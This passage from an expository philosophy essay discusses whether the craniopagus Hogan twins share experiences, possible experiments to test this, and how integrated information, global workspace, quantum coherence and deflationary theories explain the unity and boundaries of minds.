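3. Important processing of pain takes place on the way to the thalamus and within it. For a pain in Krista's arm, Krista's brain does this work, and Tatiana's brain has access to it.
4. When both girls feel the pain, that part of it is therefore a single experience belonging to both.

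The step about copying is the most doubtful. On some theories, activity becomes conscious only when it interacts with much of the rest of the brain, which is different for each sister. Cochrane replies that these interactions may make a pain conscious without determining where its content is. He adds that repeatedly copying the same content would be wasteful, and that evolution tends to reuse what is already there.

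That reply shows that sharing is possible, but does little to show that it is likely. Nerve fibres carry signals that cause further activity in Tatiana's own brain, rather than giving her direct access to activity in Krista's thalamus. If Tatiana's experience is located in her own brain, she has a second pain. Cochrane is right that brains avoid needless copying, but two brains with two sets of sensory areas can already produce two experiences.

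The twins' remarks about pain do not settle which of these views is right. Asked who gets a headache, Tatiana answered, "both of us, it's like… big". But when Tatiana landed on her bottom while sledging, Krista said she had felt it and it hadn't hurt. Cochrane can say the girls shared the sensation but differed in how unpleasant they found it, while a critic can say Krista received an incomplete copy of Tatiana's sensation.

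Sharing also conflicts with a strong view of unity, in which every part of an experience depends on the whole. Cochrane imagines two people who share the experience of the note D, but one hears it with F sharp and the other with F natural. The chords sound different, but he thinks the D contributes the same quality to both. Gómez-Emilsson holds that blue beside yellow differs from blue alone, so he would presumably say that the two people do not have the same experience of D.

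If Cochrane is right, minds are harder to count but can still be counted. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, treat a subject as the largest possible bundle of experiences that are all experienced together. Suppose the sisters share a pain, Krista alone feels herself move her left arm, and Tatiana alone feels herself move her right. One bundle contains the pain and Krista's feeling of movement, and the other contains the same pain and Tatiana's feeling of movement. There are still two subjects, although they overlap. This overlap is the between-persons version of partial unity, and it breaks the rule on which Gómez-Emilsson based his argument for sharp edges.

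In *Introspective Misidentification*, Langland-Hassan argues that a twin might be aware, from the inside, of a state in her sister's mind and mistake it for one of her own. Both sisters might then say "I have a pain" when there is only one pain, belonging to one of them. Philosophers generally think that someone who feels a pain can't be wrong about whose it is. Langland-Hassan doesn't claim that the Hogans make this mistake, because too little is known about their anatomy and about how introspection works.

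In *Combining Minds*, a 2019 book that Cochrane discusses, the philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that the number of persons doesn't determine how unified consciousness is. Two persons might share much of their experience, and one person's experience might be divided. So the Hogans' distinct personalities show that there are two girls, but not whether they share any experience.

*Shared consciousness and asymmetry* argues that sharing experiences would not give one twin the same knowledge of her sister's mind as of her own. If Tatiana and Krista shared a single pain, Tatiana would know that she had it because she felt it. But it is not obvious that she could know from the feeling that Krista had it too.

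### What experiments could settle

A test could establish whether information crosses between the Hogans at all. A computer could show one sister one of four pictures, chosen at random, while the other, blindfolded and wearing headphones, pressed a button to say which it was. In 20 trials, she would guess about five correctly by luck, and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of guessing 12 or more. Nobody else in the room should know the answer. Sensors on the sisters' necks and faces could check for the small movements Carmel had in mind.

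Cochrane suggests testing the silent conversations by having the sisters agree in their heads on a number between one and a thousand, then say it aloud at the same moment. Two people guessing at random would match about once in a thousand tries, but the sisters might match more often without communicating, because people have favourite numbers and these two have spent their lives together. A stricter test would be to show a random number to one sister and have the other say it.

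Repeating the strobe-light test could help show whether Krista's brain receives a nerve signal or her electrodes only pick up the spread of Tatiana's field. If it is only the field, Krista's signal would have the same timing as Tatiana's and weaken with distance from Tatiana's visual cortex. A nerve signal could produce a separate peak over Krista's own visual cortex, probably some milliseconds later.

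Distinguishing a shared experience from a copied one is far harder. Cochrane concedes that no report or practical test could do it on its own. Matching activity that was clearly out of step between the two brains would favour copies, but activity that was in step could be one process or two. If both sisters reported seeing movement while the area for visual motion was active in only one brain, that would suggest sharing. But a critic could reply that the experience arises only when that area interacts with other areas, which each sister has separately.

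In principle, researchers could try to change the quality of one sister's pain without changing the other's. Success would show that there were two pains, whereas there would be only one if such a change were impossible. Injecting a painkiller into Krista's arm wouldn't test this, because it would stop the signal before it reached either brain. Researchers would have to make the change after the paths to the two brains divide, with more precision than any safe technique now allows.

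In 2011 the girls' step-grandfather accepted tests they needed for their health but told Dominus that he would not let anyone "poke and prod and experiment on them". According to Wikipedia's *Krista and Tatiana Hogan*, the twins were 19 in 2026 and lived with their mother in Vernon, British Columbia. Now that they are adults, each would have to agree to any test, because testing one involves the other.

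Even excellent results would come from only one pair of twins. Each twin also has an unusually short corpus callosum and hemispheres of unequal size, so what passes between the twins may depend on much more than the band of tissue. The Hogans' brains developed around their connection from before birth, and nobody knows whether two adult brains could learn to use such a connection. Cochrane thinks ordinary people could come to share experiences if someone connected their brains and gave them time to adapt.

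## Do theories without fields explain unity and edges any better?

Theorists who don't appeal to fields still have to explain what joins the woman's backache to the sound of the bell in one experience, and what keeps her neighbour's toothache out of it. Integrated information theory has the most explicit rule for edges, which is that among overlapping systems, only the most integrated one is conscious.

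### The most integrated system wins

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, base the rule on the observation that an experience has definite contents. Someone who wakes up and sees the wall, the bed and her own body experiences that whole scene, not just its left half, and does not also experience the wall behind her head. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be a definite set of parts.

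To find that set, one scores each group of units, such as nerve cells or logic gates, by how much its hold on its own past and future weakens when one cuts connections inside it. For the future, the loss from a particular cut is

φ = p × log₂(p / q)

- p is the probability of the next state that the group's present state most strongly favours.
- q is the probability of that same next state after the cut has replaced the lost signals with random ones.

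Suppose two units are both on, and each copies the other at every step. Both will certainly be on at the next step, so p is 1. If the connection into one of them is cut, that unit is equally likely to be on or off at the next step, so q is 0.5 and the loss is 1. A similar calculation covers the past, and the smaller of the two results counts. The score for the whole group is the loss from the cut that causes the least loss relative to the number of connections it severs.

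In the smallest example, three units called A, B and C influence one another. A alone scores 0.04, A and B together score 0.17, and all three score 0.13. A and B together have the highest score, so they form the conscious system. C is outside it, and neither A alone nor the trio has an experience of its own.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) apply the rule repeatedly to eight units in *System Integrated Information*. The rule first selects a single unit with a strong connection to itself, which scores 0.49. Among the groups that don't include that unit, a ring of five scores highest, at 0.12. The remaining two units form a pair that scores 0.06. Groups of two, three or four units from the ring score poorly because they can always be divided without cutting a strong connection. Adding the fifth unit closes the ring and raises the score, but adding a sixth from outside creates a new weak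 link and lowers it.

This approach has an advantage over field strength or coherence because nobody has to choose a threshold. In principle, one comparison explains why a patch of the woman's cortex has no mind of its own, why a choir has none, and why two people who lean their heads together still have separate minds.

No one knows whether the edge falls in the right place. The theory requires comparing a system's subsets, and a group of 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It also requires comparing different sizes of unit and lengths of time. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has computed the theory's quantities for any real physical system.

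The step from experience to the rule is also weak, and Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, finds the connection unclear. The woman's experience may have definite contents, but a smaller group of her cells could still have another experience she knows nothing about. Barrett and colleagues think it's reasonable to claim that there are no such overlapping experiences, but they accept that this isn't obvious from introspection.

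### A change on the other side of the world

The rule compares systems, so a change elsewhere can make a system lose its consciousness. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, imagines a grid of brains, each wired to a few neighbours. A grid of ten brains is far less integrated than any one of them. But on this theory a suitable grid's integration increases as it grows, so at some point, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid becomes more integrated than any brain in it. Every brain in the grid then loses its separate consciousness at once, even though the last one was added far from most of the others and has had no effect on them.

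If the last brain joined on the opposite side of the Earth from the woman, even light would take about 40 milliseconds to reach her. She would lose her experience before any signal arrived. No physical law forbids this, since nothing measurable in her brain changes. But observers in relative motion would disagree about when in her afternoon it happened, so the edge appears to depend on the observer's frame of reference. The theory's present mathematics, which updates all the units simultaneously, does not include relativity.

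Tononi told Mørch that noise in the connections would stop a grid from becoming more integrated beyond a certain size, so real brains might never be overtaken. She replies that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that simpler conscious things could be overtaken even in practice. Barrett and colleagues instead defend the theory by arguing that it can call consciousness intrinsic in the sense that it doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view, even if outside matter has some bearing on it. This reading removes the contradiction Mørch found, but a disagreement between moving observers would still mean that consciousness depends on point of view.

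### A maximum that does nothing

In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, Blackmon (2021) objects that whether a system is the maximum depends only on how it compares with other systems. Suppose surgeons wire the conscious part of the woman's brain into a larger, more integrated system, but ensure that this part receives exactly the signals it would have received anyway. Its cells behave as they would have done, and she goes on saying that her back hurts. Yet according to the theory, that part of her brain is no longer conscious in its own right.

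Blackmon also argues that anyone who knew that the theory was true, and that she was conscious, could conclude without checking that nothing that includes her is more integrated than she is. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, also objects to the rule, because beings that are broadly alike in behaviour, self-report and sophistication could differ in whether they are conscious at all.

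Tononi's defence appeals to parsimony, since he would rather accept one conscious system than many overlapping ones whose existence would make no further difference. Albantakis and colleagues state this as a principle, "what exists is what exists the most", and hold that the other candidates do not exist as systems at all. Blackmon replies that the theory has fewer conscious things but more kinds of thing, because two systems with the same physical description can differ in whether they are conscious.

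Blackmon's objection is strong when it comes to behaviour. The woman's reports about the edge of her experience are no evidence for the rule, because a scientist who knew how each cell responds to its inputs could predict all of them without working out which system was the maximum.

Dropping the rule would not remove the difficulty. If the woman's brain lost one cell, the rest would almost certainly be enough for an experience. Either the rest is already conscious with that cell in place, and there are two overlapping subjects in her head, or it isn't, and the reason is a single cell outside it. Mørch argues that nearly every theory, including global workspace theory, faces this choice unless it denies that consciousness consists of more basic properties. She thinks integrated information theory should deny this, while Blackmon prefers to accept overlapping minds. A field theorist has the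 same problem with a region of the field and the same region minus a thin slice.

### How degrees multiply minds

A theory that allows conscious systems to overlap may have to accept a vast number of them. In *System, Subsystem, Hive*, Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016) think that a measure of how conscious a system is should be graded, because experience is richer at some times than at others. Suppose such a measure gives the woman's brain a score of 100, and 99.999 without one particular cell. If every system with a positive score is conscious, both are conscious. A brain of 86 billion cells contains 86 billion systems that lack one cell and about 3.7 × 10²¹ that lack two. The score may also stay high if the system includes her shoes or her neighbour.

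One remedy would be to calculate the score for every subset and look for peaks. An ordinary brain might have one peak and a split brain two. Fekete and colleagues consider this ad hoc, because nobody can check from outside whether minds are at the peaks. They look instead for what they call a systemic property. A system has this property if, however one divides it in two, the parts running separately produce a different result from the whole, and if the system is not itself such a part of anything larger.

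Fekete and colleagues illustrate the idea with a swarm of bees. If the presence of other bees changed the rules by which each bee's brain works, the swarm might have a mind. If other bees only provide sights, sounds and smells, each brain could in principle go through the same activity in a dream, and a swarm mind would explain nothing extra. By this standard, a choir has no mind if its singers only hear and see one another. This is a better reason to deny the choir a mind than the weakness of the singers' fields, because it concerns how their brains work. But a scientist can often describe the same influence either as an input or as part of the system's own rules. Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the model, so two scientists could still count different numbers of minds.

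They doubt that integrated information meets their standard, because it is a property of a system's state at one moment. No one has ruled out that its maximum is at the back of the woman's brain while she watches a film and at the front while she discusses it, with no cells in common. They propose instead measuring the structure of all the activity a brain could produce in a given state of consciousness. This makes the edge less likely to shift abruptly, but they only hypothesise that the measure is systemic.

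### What the brain broadcasts

In global workspace theory, the edge lies between information that the brain broadcasts and information that it doesn't. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have described a mechanism that could make this edge fairly sharp. A briefly shown picture first produces activity in the visual areas. If that activity is strong enough, feedback amplifies it and it suddenly spreads through much of the cortex, about a third of a second after the picture appears. The researchers call this sudden spread ignition. If the initial activity is too weak, it dies away.

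In one experiment, people saw a digit and then, after a varying delay, a pattern that could hide it. As the delay increased, early brain activity changed gradually, but late activity jumped, much as people's reports of seeing the digit did. The behaviour of the cells produces this threshold, so a theorist doesn't have to choose one.

Ignition determines whether the sound of the bell enters a workspace, but not what counts as one workspace. Workspace theory explains privacy well, since no nerve carries the man's toothache to the woman's broadcasting network. It is less clear about larger systems, because a television station also makes information available to many specialised users, and most people don't think this gives a country a mind. A workspace theorist could require the users to work together quickly enough to control a single body, but would then have to explain why control matters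 to experience.

Workspace theory explains access, which is a complete account of unity only for a functionalist who thinks phenomenal unity is nothing more than access. According to *Only consciousness truly exists?*, integrated information theory is mainly about the subjective character of experience, while workspace theory is an attempt to find its functional and neural correlates.

Many workspace theorists think the workspace holds very little at once, perhaps a single item, but the woman seems to experience the chair, the smell of grass and her backache at the same moment. They can reply that these items alternate quickly and that she only seems to experience them all at once. Memory would then account for much of the unity of her experience.

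The COGITATE consortium tested both theories in 2025 by recording brain activity while people looked at pictures. It did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and it generally did not find the ignition that workspace theory predicted when a picture disappeared. Barrett and colleagues note that these experiments did not measure integrated information, even indirectly, so the rule for edges remains untested. Another consortium, INTREPID, is investigating whether experience changes when researchers prevent already silent cells from firing. Integrated information theory predicts a change, because it treats what the cells could have done as part of the system.

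### Quantum coherence

Quantum physics, where David Pearce looks for unity, has a kind of whole that an ordinary field lacks. We can describe a field completely by listing its value at every point. But two particles can be in a joint state in which their spins are certain to be opposite, although neither has a definite spin of its own:

|ψ⟩ = (|↑↓⟩ + |↓↑⟩) / √2

The arrows stand for spin up and spin down. Describing each particle separately does not fully describe this state. Pearce proposes that cells responding to different features enter coherent joint states, and that each such state is a unified experience. This is a better account of what joins the parts than continuity is.

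The usual objection is decoherence. A joint state loses its detectable coherence when its parts interact with their surroundings, and a brain is warm, wet and crowded. When a nerve cell fires, roughly a million ions end up in different places than if it had not fired, and anything that collides with them carries away information about the difference. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a cell could remain in a combination of firing and not firing for only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, he estimated 10⁻¹³ seconds. Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski disputed his assumptions about microtubules and arrived at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least ten times shorter than a nerve impulse.

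Pearce accepts that his coherent states last femtoseconds or less. In one femtosecond, light travels 0.3 thousandths of a millimetre, less than the width of a nerve cell. If the cells for the backache and the bell are 6 centimetres apart, light needs 200,000 femtoseconds to travel between them, so nothing can pass from one to the other in one femtosecond. They would need to share a state prepared earlier.

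Decoherence also makes a poor edge. It occurs because the brain becomes entangled with its surroundings, so the joint state extends past the skull into the environment. The coherence detectable within the brain fades gradually. As with the electromagnetic field, the natural unit is too large, and choosing a smaller one requires a threshold.

Pearce predicts that sufficiently sensitive interference experiments on networks of nerve cells would reveal coherent states that match the structure of experience. He says that finding only ordinary, classical behaviour would refute him, but such experiments are far beyond present techniques.

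### No further fact, or no exact number

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that nothing about unity remains to be explained once we know what a brain does with its information. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he denied that everything comes together at any place or moment for an inner viewer. On his account, the brain processes the bell and the backache in parallel, and some results gain more influence than others over speech, memory and action. He later compared this influence to fame. Nobody can say exactly how many admirers make a person famous, and there may likewise be no fact about whether a very faint itch was conscious.

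Dennett's approach also explains why experience might seem sharper than it is. He suggested looking straight ahead while holding a playing card at arm's length to one side, then moving it towards the centre. People are surprised by how close to the centre it must get before they can identify it. The whole scene had seemed detailed because the brain doesn't represent the missing detail as missing. Similarly, nothing in the woman's brain represents her neighbour's toothache or marks it as absent, so she notices no ragged border.

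This is a good explanation of why she would report a sharp edge even if the underlying process were gradual. It won't satisfy someone who thinks that a pain is either felt or not, whatever anyone reports. But that person can't use her report as evidence for a sharp edge if she would report the same thing without one.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering, extends this approach to counting minds. He regards "conscious" as a label people apply to certain processes, not the name of a further property to be discovered. The number of minds in a brain then depends partly on where we draw the lines, and one mind can be inside another. As with fuzzy edges, the amount of suffering may depend on a convention.

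Schwitzgebel and Nelson reach a related conclusion without treating consciousness as a matter of labelling. They argue that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number. Integrated information theory implies that if engineers could connect two brains one fibre at a time, a single fibre would turn two minds into one, which is hard to believe. There may instead be stages at which it is true neither that there are two minds nor that there is one. Whoever was speaking at each stage could still feel that their experience was complete, since people can report only what reaches the parts of the brain that produce speech.

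### The theories compared

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) observe in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* that theories are hard to compare because they are meant to explain different things. Their seven questions include binding, under the contents of consciousness, but not where a mind ends. The table compares the theories only on unity and edges.

| Theory | What unifies | What sets the edge | Is the edge all-or-nothing? | What would count against it |
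|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuous field** | Belonging to one field | A chosen field strength | No | Separate minds in brains whose fields overlap strongly |
| **Topological pockets** | Being inside the same pocket | A closed surface in the field | Yes, if such surfaces exist | No suitable surfaces in a brain's field, or no change in experience when they break |
| **Integrated information** | Influence that no cut leaves intact | The highest score among overlapping systems | Yes | No change in experience when researchers disable cells that were already silent |
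| **Global workspace** | Availability to the same processes | Ignition | Nearly, for each item; unclear for the whole workspace | Clear experiences without ignition |
| **Quantum coherence** | A joint state that has no complete description part by part | Loss of coherence to the surroundings | No | Only classical behaviour in sensitive tests of nerve cells |
| **Deflationary views** | Nothing beyond what the brain does with information | The reach of that influence, or a convention | No | Effects of unity that no account of the brain's organisation could predict |
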